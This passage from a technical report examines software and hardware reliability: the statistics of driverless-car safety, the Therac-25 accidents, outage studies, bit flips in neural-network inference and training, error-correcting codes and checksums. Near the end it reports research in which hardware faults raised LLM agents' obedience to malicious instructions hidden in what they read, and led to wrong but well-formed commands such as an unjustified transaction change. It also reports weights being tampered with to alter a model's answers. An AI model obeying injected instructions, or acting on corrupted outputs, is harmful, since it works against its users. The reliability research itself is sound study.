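Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Measuring the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on roughly 100 deaths.

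Driverless taxis have since covered distances of this order. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. At least two people have died in crashes involving its taxis. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo taxi and another car then hit him. The taxi does not appear to have caused either crash, but if both deaths count, the upper bound on the death rate is 5 per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, it would be 2.4, about twice the human rate in the RAND report. These mileage figures are therefore compatible with a fleet that is much safer than human drivers or one that is more dangerous.

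Injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same areas, although the margin of error was wide. The researchers work for the company, and part of the comparison relies on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported, but it is hard to attribute a difference this large to these limitations alone.

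Deaths could plausibly have fallen by a similar proportion if fatal crashes are simply more severe versions of ordinary ones. But a rare design fault might cause a fatal crash without causing any minor ones first. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. No child was hurt, so a count of injuries would not include these events.

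The recall also shows a problem with adding up miles. Waymo updates its software regularly, so the 127 million miles were driven with many versions. As Littlewood and Strigini warn, a correction can introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out by observation is to run the corrected program for a long time. Most updates probably make the cars safer, but that is a judgement about Waymo's engineers that the mileage of older versions cannot prove.

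Even this record is short compared with what hardware targets require. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 127 million miles take about 5 million hours. If no failures occurred in that time, the record would support a failure rate no higher than about 600 FIT, which is 60 times the strictest automotive target for random hardware failures.

### Faults in learned models

A tester has to know the right answer. For a program that sorts numbers, the specification defines it as the same numbers in ascending order. Nobody can write a comparable rule for identifying which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train networks for this task. They use images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and these marks define the right answer only for those images.

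Checking the code does not reveal a network's errors, because they come from the learned weights. Testing a network on one image also does not show that it will handle a similar one correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Ordinary software has a related weakness. Littlewood and Strigini contrast it with other kinds of engineering, in which a structure that survives an unusually heavy load can normally cope with a lighter one. Software has no general equivalent of load, so passing a difficult test gives engineers little evidence about how it will handle untested inputs.

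A fatal crash in March 2018 shows how learned and hand-written software can fail together. A test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path properly. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, and the safety driver was not watching the road. An accident register would probably list all of this as one software failure, although better training of the network would have fixed only part of it.

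Faults in a network are also harder to correct than faults in conventional code. A programmer can change the faulty line and examine what else depends on it. Developers usually correct a network by adding examples and retraining it, which adjusts a very large number of weights at once. The retrained network may recognise a cyclist that the old one missed but misclassify an image that the old one got right. Previous test results are then only a rough guide, so the developers have to repeat the tests.

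### What outage records count

Since testing cannot establish very low failure rates for software, records of actual failures are the main basis for comparing it with hardware. The best-known records come from Tandem Computers, whose machines kept working when individual parts broke. Gray, who worked there, examined seven months of customer reports from more than 2,000 systems and found 166 failures, or one per 7.8 years of operation. He excluded recurring problems in new products and failures of disks that had no duplicate, which left 107 failures. Mistakes in administration and maintenance caused 42% of these, software 25%, hardware 18%, and power cuts and other outside events 14%.

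Five years later, the breakdown of causes was very different. Gray (1990), in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, attributed 62% of reported outages to software and 15% to operators. Hardware, maintenance and all other causes together accounted for at most 23%. Gray concluded that hardware had become a minor source of outages, even after allowing for underreporting of operators' mistakes.

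Parts in Tandem's machines broke often. Gray estimated that the systems in the 1985 study had about 50,000 hardware faults, but duplicate parts took over, so fewer than one in a thousand faults interrupted service. The figures therefore show how well redundancy deals with random faults, but they are little evidence of how reliable a single processor is. Engineers still often cite these studies as evidence that hardware is more reliable than software.

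Hardware causes more failures than software in supercomputers, where a job usually stops if one of its processors fails. Schroeder and Gibson's *A Large-Scale Study of Failures in High-Performance Computing Systems* (2006) covers 22 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory over nine years. Depending on the type of system, hardware caused between 30% and more than 60% of the failures, and software caused between 5% and 24%. Similarly, GPUs and their memory caused about half of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run.

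Even within one machine, whether hardware or software has the worse record can depend on the measure. Di Martino and colleagues studied the Blue Waters supercomputer in *Lessons Learned from the Analysis of System Failures at Petascale* (2014). Hardware caused 42% of its failures and 23% of the repair time, while software caused 20% of the failures and 53% of the repair time. A technician can replace a broken part quickly, but a failed file system may stop the entire machine while people find the cause.

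Software errors caused unusually little disruption in the American telephone network. Kuhn (1997), in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, analysed two years of large outages and multiplied the length of each by the number of customers affected. By this measure, software errors caused 2% of the lost service, hardware 7% and overloads 44%. Kuhn notes that about half of the software in a telephone switch was there to detect and correct errors, and that calls could be routed around a failed switch. A flight computer has no equivalent of rerouting if its program stops for a few seconds.

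| Study | What it counted | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, 1985 | Tandem outages | 18% | 25% |
| Gray, 1990 | Tandem outages | under 23% | 62% |
| Kuhn | Telephone outages | 19% | 14% |
| Kuhn | Customer-minutes lost | 7% | 2% |
| Schroeder and Gibson | Supercomputer failures | 30% to over 60% | 5–24% |
| Di Martino and colleagues | Supercomputer failures | 42% | 20% |
| Di Martino and colleagues | Repair time | 23% | 53% |

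The percentages also depend on how people classify mistakes. Kuhn counted both a botched software upgrade and a botched power supply repair as human error. If mistakes in upgrades and data entry count as software failures and mistakes in repairs count as hardware failures, software's share of the lost telephone service rises to about 9% and hardware's to 14%. Diagnoses can also be wrong. *On the Unreliability of Programs*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, describes years of occasional crashes in old, apparently correct code, which turned out to be caused by a faulty memory chip.

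All these studies count events that somebody noticed, usually because a service stopped. They leave out wrong results that looked normal, whether from a defective chip or program, although such results can matter more for safety than outages.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the standard example of harm from software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, and at least three of them died as a result. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

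The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient at full strength. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had separate electrical and mechanical safeguards, called interlocks, that prevented this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

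At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed the electron treatment, but the machine delivered the strong beam used for X-rays, with no target in its path. Only an experienced operator typed fast enough to trigger the fault, which helps explain why tests had not found it.

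A different fault caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the position of the turntable only if a counter was not zero. The counter went up by one each time a setup routine ran, but it could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero every 256th time. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the program skipped the check.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL considered random hardware faults but not programming errors, and estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. The company changed the switch arrangement and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The Tyler accidents happened the following spring.

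The Therac-20's software had the same fault that caused the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks shut off the beam, so the fault blew fuses instead of overdosing patients. A count of software faults would rate the two machines equally despite the difference in patient injuries. Ganssle wrote in 2002 that engineers have traditionally distrusted software and given dangerous machines a hardware interlock that takes over if the program crashes. AECL eventually added an independent hardware shutdown to the Therac-25 too.

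### Whether hardware can be the more reliable part

Hardware's advantage is clearest in interlocks. A fuse or a limit switch has one simple task, and engineers can test it in nearly every condition that matters. Most of its remaining faults are random, so engineers can measure their rate and add a second device to take over when the first one breaks. Tandem's results suggest that this also works for much larger systems, since its customers averaged 73 years between outages caused by hardware. Engineers have no comparable way to achieve a very low failure rate in complex software, because testing takes too long and identical copies contain identical faults. Even separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

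The argument for hardware weakens as the hardware becomes more complex. Littlewood and Strigini reject the advice to "build it in hardware instead", because an electronic circuit that does everything a complex program does may be just as hard to get right. They compare a software thermostat with a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, which is easier to trust because it does much less. They see some merit in the advice, since designers who have to build everything in hardware may leave out unnecessary functions. Modern AI accelerators don't limit designers in this way. They have billions of transistors and their own design faults, and they can miscalculate without warning.

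A program without faults has a failure rate of zero until someone changes the program or what it has to do, whereas even a perfectly designed chip is exposed to particle strikes and wear. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that careful development and proof are evidence that a program may be perfect, which is a different claim from saying that it fails once in a given number of hours. A claim of perfection is credible for a program of a few lines that runs without an operating system, as some reactor protection software could in principle, but not for millions of lines of driving software.

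A simple hardware interlock can be more reliable than a large program, and a small, correct program can be more reliable than the chip it runs on. In a driverless car, both the chips and the software are complex, but engineers can measure how often chips fail at random and install duplicates to guard against those failures. They have no equally effective method for dealing with the learned model's errors. Moving the model into hardware would not help, because a chip with the same weights built into its circuits would fail to detect the same pedestrians.

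## What a hardware fault does to a neural network

Developers often store a network's weights in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and seven hold the fraction. If E is the whole number in the exponent bits and F the one in the fraction bits, the size of the weight is

2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + F/128).

For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 and F is 0. If a particle strike flips the lowest fraction bit, F becomes 1 and the weight becomes about 0.504. If it flips the top exponent bit, which counts for 128, E becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

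The other 14 flips do much less. Flipping the sign gives −0.5. Flipping one of the remaining fraction bits raises the weight to 0.75 at most, and flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles it to 1. The other six exponent bits hold a 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight, often to almost nothing. A network usually still works after losing one weight among billions. Only one flip in sixteen makes this weight enormous, and the same is true of most other weights, because the top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2.

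### How an error spreads

A network layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the weight of 0.5 is multiplied by an input of 0.1, contributing 0.05 to the sum. After the small flip it contributes 0.0504, which hardly matters among thousands of other products. After the large flip it contributes 1.7 × 10³⁷, which is so large that the other products have almost no effect on the sum. The layer's other outputs are still correct because they use different weights.

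Language models usually have a normalisation step that keeps numbers in a moderate range. A common version divides every number in a list by the list's root mean square, a measure of typical size. In a list of 4,096 numbers that should all be about 1, a single wrong value of 10 raises the root mean square to 1.012 and shrinks the correct numbers by about 1%. A single wrong value of a million raises it to about 15,600. The wrong number then becomes 64, which looks unremarkable, but the correct ones shrink to about 0.00006. Normalisation therefore handles small errors quite well, but a large one can reduce the rest of the list to almost zero.

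An activation function then changes each number separately. The simplest one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU therefore removes a huge negative error but lets a huge positive one through.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured how these effects combine in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. Errors in the early and middle layers did less damage than errors in the last three or four blocks of layers, where few later layers remain to correct them. Within the last block, the most vulnerable layer was the one that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. A single flip there reduced one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84% to 77%. The layer that expands a short list into a longer one was the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion dilutes an error and compression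 concentrates it. This is plausible, but they compared only a few types of layer.

### Errors while a model is in use

During inference, which means running a finished model, a transient error in one calculation can spoil one answer but does not carry over to the next. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every answer until somebody reloads the weights. In a driving computer that processes 30 camera images a second, the calculation error might spoil the result for one image, while the flipped bit could affect the results for every image until the computer restarts.

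Huang and colleagues ran 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming, flipping one bit per trial and running ten trials for each question. On one programming test, the models' average accuracy was 42.4% without faults, 40.2% when a calculation went wrong while the model was processing the question, and 38.2% when the flip was in a stored weight. Across all the tests, average accuracy fell by about five percentage points at most. These figures don't measure how often a user would encounter a fault, only its effect once it has occurred.

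An error can also spread beyond the model if the model controls other software. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. They used models with 27 and 30 billion weights. In each of more than 4,300 runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped until the run ended.

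When a badly formed command failed, some agents noticed and tried again. Depending on the model, they still completed the task in 3% to 26% of such cases. They never recovered when the fault made the model repeat a single token (a word or part of a word) until it reached its length limit. On a test with household devices, the main model's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%.

### Errors during training

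Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network processes some text and the program calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions were. In the backward pass, the program calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would alter the loss. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. If a hardware fault corrupts a gradient, the optimiser adjusts the weights incorrectly, and the error stays in the model after the chip is working normally again, unless later updates undo it.

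Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated intermittent faults by flipping bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix multiplications. They first tried every bit position on a model with 60 million weights, and only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect, as the bfloat16 example suggests.

The model's loss increased with the frequency of faults once they occurred more than about once every thousand training steps. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one of every thousand steps. It was 4.33 with a fault in one of every hundred steps, 4.77 with one in every ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

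Most training programs already contain a partial defence called gradient clipping. The program combines all the gradients into one overall size, the norm, and scales them down if the norm exceeds a limit τ. Each gradient g becomes

(τ / norm) × g.

Gradient clipping prevents a huge wrong gradient from changing the weights too much, but it also shrinks all the correct gradients in the same step. If the norm is infinite, the scaling factor τ / norm is zero and the step's gradients are lost. In a large cluster, where the GPUs average their gradients, one faulty GPU could waste a step for thousands of others. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this risk but did not test it, because they trained on a single GPU.

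Permanent faults can do more harm because the same circuit fails repeatedly. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) carried out 7,664 complete training runs on models with 124 and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs and had one simulated defect. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

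Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the number format, ended within 1% of the normal perplexity of 28.5. In some of the rest, the loss jumped repeatedly until training collapsed. In others, it settled at a slightly worse level without any alarm. Some runs had a normal-looking loss while their weights drifted steadily away from those of a fault-free run. Some models with nearly normal perplexity were less accurate on separate tests of reading and reasoning.

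The number format affected how visible the damage was. With the smaller model, 42% of runs in an 8-bit format crashed, but only 0.5% finished with a noticeably changed perplexity. In FP16, an older 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits than bfloat16, 17% crashed and 11% finished with such a change. A developer who worries about silent damage might reasonably prefer the 8-bit format, even though more runs crash.

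### Which errors fade and which persist

The studies disagree about whether faults do more harm in the forward pass or the backward pass of training. Altenbernd and colleagues found that almost all lasting damage came from faults in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass were among the most harmful, while faults in the final gradients for the weights did little harm. The difference in equipment probably explains part of the disagreement. With 16 GPUs, averaging reduces one GPU's wrong gradient to a sixteenth of its size, a protection that training on a single GPU lacks.

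*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the parts of a language model, using two small models with 124 and 135 million weights. The important difference was between parts of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. The model calculates a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each token. It compares the query with the keys to get a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The model then mixes the values in these proportions.

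An error in a value produced a large jump in the loss, but the jump faded as training continued. An error in a query or key produced only a small jump, yet left the largest deviation at the end. Softmax helps to explain this because it makes the proportions add up to 1 whatever the scores are. The output therefore has a normal size even if the model has mixed the wrong tokens, and the optimiser keeps updating the model based on the wrong mixture.

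In the backward pass, the location of the fault mattered much less than the size of the gradients. Flipping the exponent bit with place value 32 multiplies a number by 2³², about 4 billion, if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. In a gradient of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ this bit is 0, so a flip makes the gradient about 4 billion times too large. If the program first multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, every gradient grows by the same factor, and this bit becomes 1 in the example gradient. The flip then shrinks the gradient to almost zero, which does little harm. The program divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before it updates the weights, so normal training does not change.

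### Detecting the damage, and the cost

The check that needs the least computation looks for infinity or "not a number" in the loss and skips the update if it finds either. Tyagi and colleagues found that this turned many crashes in FP16 into brief disturbances. The check cannot detect an error that stays within the normal range of numbers, and some of the FP16 models that finished training were still much worse than normal.

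Altenbernd and colleagues instead watch how much the optimiser changes the weights. Their program flags a step if the typical size of the update jumps by more than

20 × μ / √ΔG,

where μ is the average jump early in training and ΔG is the increase in the gradient norm. If the norm rises by 1, the update has to jump by 20 times the usual amount to set off the alarm. If the norm rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. The program then repeats the step.

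Tests of the check used models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, trained for 10,000 steps with a fault about once every 100 steps. Without the check, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With it, the final loss matched that of fault-free training, and each step took about 1% longer. The tests somewhat favoured the check because the simulated fault never returned when a step was repeated, whereas a real intermittent fault could.

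Xia and colleagues' program calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results, checks for numbers that grow abnormally on one GPU compared with the others, and scales the gradients as described above. They tested it on models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights, injecting 813 faults per run, each of which corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected training ended with a perplexity within 0.2 of normal.

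| | Models (weights) | Simulated faults | Protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 60 million to 1.3 billion | Intermittent, about one per 100 steps | Repeat a step after an abnormal update | About 1% |
| Tyagi and colleagues | 124 and 355 million | Permanent, one defect per run, 7,664 runs | Skip an update if the loss is not a finite number | Close to zero |
| Xia and colleagues | 0.6 and 1 billion | Transient, 813 per run | Duplicate, monitor and rescale | 1.7% to 6.8% |

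Overheads depend on the equipment and the software. When Xia and colleagues ran their own version of Altenbernd's method, its overhead was 11% to 12% and it removed only part of the damage. They were comparing a competing method with their own, so an independent test would be more convincing. Xia's own system also missed more than half of the forward-pass faults that corrupted only ten numbers. The final models were still nearly normal, partly because rescaling protected the backward pass and partly because many of the missed errors must have been harmless.

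### How realistic the injected faults are

All these experiments inject far more faults than occur in a real cluster, where operators notice silent corruption only every week or two. The high rates let researchers study the effects in a reasonable time, but the results don't predict how much a real training run would lose.

A more serious uncertainty is how closely the faults introduced in experiments resemble real ones. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that flipping bits in weights or in a layer's results is fast but doesn't account for how a GPU executes a program. Flipping bits in individual GPU instructions is more realistic and can also make the program crash. Simulating the circuits is even more accurate, but far too slow for a whole language model.

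Tyagi and colleagues got around this by simulating defects in small parts of an NVIDIA H100, recording more than 6,000 error patterns and replaying them during training. Four of the seven researchers worked at NVIDIA. Theirs is probably the most realistic of the training experiments, but they gave extra weight to single-bit flips, which were a minority in Tung and colleagues' GPU simulation.

Evidence from real defective machines is scarce. In a 2025 study described by Altenbernd and colleagues, Ma and colleagues trained models on faulty machines from a production cluster. The faults silently changed gradients and weights and led the models to different solutions. Checksums on the matrix multiplications mostly failed to find the errors, which suggests these faults were in other circuits. Altenbernd and colleagues, by contrast, injected faults only into matrix multiplications in their own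 experiments.

### Whether neural networks tolerate faults by nature

Tyagi and colleagues describe a common intuition that training is naturally resilient to hardware errors, because it is already noisy, clipping limits the damage, and one bad update is small compared with all the good ones. The results support this for rare, isolated faults. Most of the permanent defects did not change the final perplexity either, and a random bit flip during inference usually doesn't change the answer.

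But these statements describe typical cases. When Tyagi and colleagues made a defect occur at every opportunity in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost exactly normal. The worst 5% of runs had a perplexity of 192 or more, so an engineer who looked only at the median would wrongly conclude that the defects were harmless.

Rubey and colleagues tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. Averaged over many random faults, the rate at which the main model obeyed these instructions hardly changed, from 32.7% to 32.5%. The researchers then repeated all the tests with one fault that had caused such a failure. The rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tests with a workplace messaging system. The agent's success at its ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 56% to 58%, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the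 problem. Because the researchers chose a fault that had already done harm, the result shows that such faults exist but not that they are common.

Other faults led to commands that were correctly formed but wrong, such as an unjustified change to a transaction. Software that checks only the form of a command would let these through.

A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, depends on such rare outcomes. A network's tolerance of faults can still support the safety case if engineers measure how often errors lead to dangerous failures. Suppose a driving computer suffers 1,000 FIT of silent corruption in its network calculations. To show that dangerous failures, such as hiding a pedestrian from the braking program, occur at no more than 10 FIT, the engineers have to show that at least 99% of these errors don't cause one. If they inject 300 random faults and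 none causes a dangerous failure, they can claim this with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for failure-free testing of software. The claim holds only for road scenes like those in the test and for faults like the injected ones.

It also assumes that the faults are accidental. Scripps News reported in October 2026 that researchers at Eclypsium, a security company, had changed a model's answers by tampering with its stored weights through the hardware. Nvidia, whose platform they used, replied that the industry already knew about everything in these scenarios and that strong memory protections can block the attack.

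## Error-correcting codes and self-checking arithmetic

A computer can detect a flipped bit only if it has stored extra information to check the data against. The smallest addition is a parity bit, which the hardware sets so that a group of bits contains an even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd and the hardware can report an error. It cannot repair the error, because any bit in the group could be the one that flipped.

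### Finding the flipped bit

Richard Hamming's punched-card reader at Bell Telephone Laboratories kept making mistakes, so in 1950 he introduced a code that detects an error and finds its position. The code adds three check bits to a four-bit message to make a seven-bit word, with the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 and the message in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7.

Every position number is a different sum of 1, 2 and 4. Position 6 is 4 + 2, so checks 4 and 2 cover it. By this rule, check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even.

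To store the message 1011, the hardware first counts the 1s in positions 3, 5 and 7, which hold 1, 0 and 1. The count is already even, so check bit 1 is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three 1s, so check bit 2 is 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold two, so check bit 4 is 0.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
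| Stored word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After a flip in position 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the hardware reads the damaged word, it counts the 1s in each group again. The group for check 1 has two, so that check passes. The group for check 2 has three and the group for check 4 has one, so both checks fail. Adding their numbers gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, and the hardware flips that bit back.

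The method works only if there is a single error. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the hardware makes a miscorrection by flipping position 5, which was correct. The message becomes 0101, with three of its four bits wrong.

### Server memory

Adding three check bits to every four data bits would make memory very expensive, but longer words need proportionally fewer. With r check bits, there are 2ʳ combinations of passes and failures. One combination has to mean "no error", and each bit position, including those of the check bits, needs its own. Six check bits are too few for 64 data bits because they give only 64 combinations for 70 positions and the "no error" case. Seven give 128 combinations, which is enough for 71 positions and the "no error" case.

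Server memory adds an eighth check bit, which makes the number of 1s in the whole 72-bit word even. After one flip, this overall check fails and the hardware repairs the bit. After two flips, the overall check passes but some of the other checks fail, so the hardware reports an error without changing the word. Engineers call this code SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection". The eight check bits add 12.5% to the memory. According to *Using ECC DRAM to Adaptively Increase Memory Capacity* (2017), they are stored in an additional chip on each memory module.

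The hardware can miscorrect a word when three bits flip. If positions 3, 5 and 9 flip, the overall check fails, as it does after one flip, and the other failed checks (1, 2, 4 and 8) add up to 15. The hardware then flips position 15 and records a successful repair, although the word now has four wrong bits. Some other combinations of three flips point to a position beyond the end of the word, and the hardware can then report an uncorrectable error.

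Manufacturers also put a second code inside the memory chips, because some of today's tiny cells are unreliable. *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020) explains that these internal codes repair single flips without reporting them to the rest of the computer. When two bits have flipped, the internal code may add a third error, as in the Hamming example.

Two codes can therefore be worse than one. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) cites earlier research on memory with both an internal code and SECDED. The internal code turned about 45% of double errors into triple errors, and SECDED then miscorrected about 55% of these. About a quarter of the double errors thus became silent corruption, whereas SECDED alone would have detected them all. The newer DDR5 memory standard reduces this risk by requiring any miscorrection to stay within the same region as the original errors, typically 16 bits.

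### Surviving the loss of a chip

Many cells in a memory chip share circuits, so one circuit failure can corrupt several bits of a word at once. Sometimes an entire chip fails. A code can handle these failures if it treats all the bits that one chip contributes to a word as a single number.

Suppose three chips hold the numbers 5, 2 and 7. The hardware stores their sum, 14. It also multiplies each number by its position and stores the sum of the results, 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 7 = 30. Then the second chip fails and returns 9. The recomputed sums are 21 and 44, too high by 7 and 14. The first difference is the size of the error, and 14 divided by 7 gives the position of the faulty chip, 2. Subtracting 7 from 9 restores the original number, however many of the chip's bits were wrong.

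Real memory uses Reed–Solomon codes, which apply the same principle with an arithmetic whose results always fit in a fixed number of bits. These codes need two check numbers for each faulty number they can repair. The table shows the overhead of several designs that Kim and colleagues describe.

| Memory | Extra bits | What the code can repair |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 with SECDED | 8 per 64 (12.5%) | One flipped bit |
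| DDR4 with AMD's chip-loss code | 8 per 64 (12.5%) | One failed chip |
| DDR5 with a chip-loss code | 8 per 32 (25%), plus 8 per 128 inside each chip | One failed chip |
| HBM4 | 48 per 256 (18.8%) | One group of 16 neighbouring bits |

HBM4 is a recent generation of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI accelerators. Each access takes all its data from a single device, so HBM4 cannot use the best protection for ordinary server memory, which rebuilds a failed chip's data from the other chips. Most HBM4 systems use the check bits outside the device only to detect errors. A detection code of this length misses about 0.002% of errors, compared with 0.4% for a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SECDED) code.

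A field report on the previous generation, HBM3, found that many errors reached the processor despite the internal code. Kim and colleagues conclude that these errors arose in parts the internal code does not cover, such as the connections between the stacked layers of the memory. Their proposal, a research design rather than a product, shares one set of check bits between the internal and external codes. It would lower the overhead to 12.5% and repair either a damaged group of 16 bits or two separate bit flips.

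### Errors that memory codes miss

A memory code checks only that the data read back matches the data written. If a faulty multiplier produces 47 instead of 43, the memory controller calculates valid check bits for 47, and every later check passes.

Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU with ECC in its caches and memory, and found that defects elsewhere on the chip still caused silent corruption. Some of these defects were in the circuits that look up addresses in the cache and move data in and out. They often damaged many values at once and mostly replaced them with ordinary-looking numbers.

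Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work, can be checked with much less computation than repeating it would take. Repeating a calculation at least doubles the work, and running three copies and voting on the result takes even more.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, proposed adding check values to the data before a calculation, so that the result also contains check values. Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The program gives A a third row with its column sums, 4 and 6, and gives B a third column with its row sums, 11 and 15. Multiplying the enlarged matrices in the usual way gives:

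| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The four numbers at the top left are the product of A and B. Each row and column of the product should add up to its checksum. In row 1, for example, 19 + 22 = 41. Suppose a fault turns the 43 into 47. Row 2 then adds up to 97 instead of 93, and column 1 to 66 instead of 62. The wrong entry is where this row and column cross, and it is 4 too high, so the program can correct it without repeating the multiplication.

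For two-by-two matrices, the extra row and column raise the number of multiplications from 8 to 18. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, they add only about 0.05%. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) finds the wrong entry with two sums for each row, one plain and one weighted by position, as in the example with three memory chips.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

The example works because whole numbers add up exactly. Rounding can break the check if a row's two entries should be 130.4 and 141.4. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so the program stores 130 and 141, which add up to 271. The checksum should be 271.8, but above 256 bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so the program stores 272. The sum and the checksum therefore differ by 1 even without a fault. If a fault then changed 141 to 142, the two would match and the check would miss it.

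The program therefore has to ignore small differences, with a tolerance loose enough to avoid false alarms from rounding but tight enough to catch real errors. The usual formula for the tolerance multiplies the number of products in each sum, K, by the format's relative rounding unit, u, and holds only if K × u is at most 0.01. With 4,096 products, K × u is about 0.0005 in a 32-bit format but 32 in bfloat16, so the formula can't be used for bfloat16.

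Some networks avoid the problem by using whole numbers, usually after training. Khosla (2026) points out in *Calibrating the Checksum* that the checksums are then exact, so any disagreement indicates a fault. This is a good reason to prefer whole-number arithmetic in a driving computer if the network remains accurate enough.

### What checksums catch in practice

Gao and colleagues calculate a separate tolerance for each row from the spread of its numbers. They flipped single bits in bfloat16 results and detected every flip in the top four exponent bits, but at most 20% of those in the lowest exponent bit. On Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, the protected multiplication took about 12% longer on average. The increase in time is far larger than the 0.05% increase in multiplications because the program also has to add up the rows and calculate the tolerances.

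The checks raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration. By the rule for failure-free tests, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 100,000 multiplications cause a false alarm. A model with 1,000 multiplications per training step could still have one as often as every 33 steps on average, though each would only require repeating a calculation.

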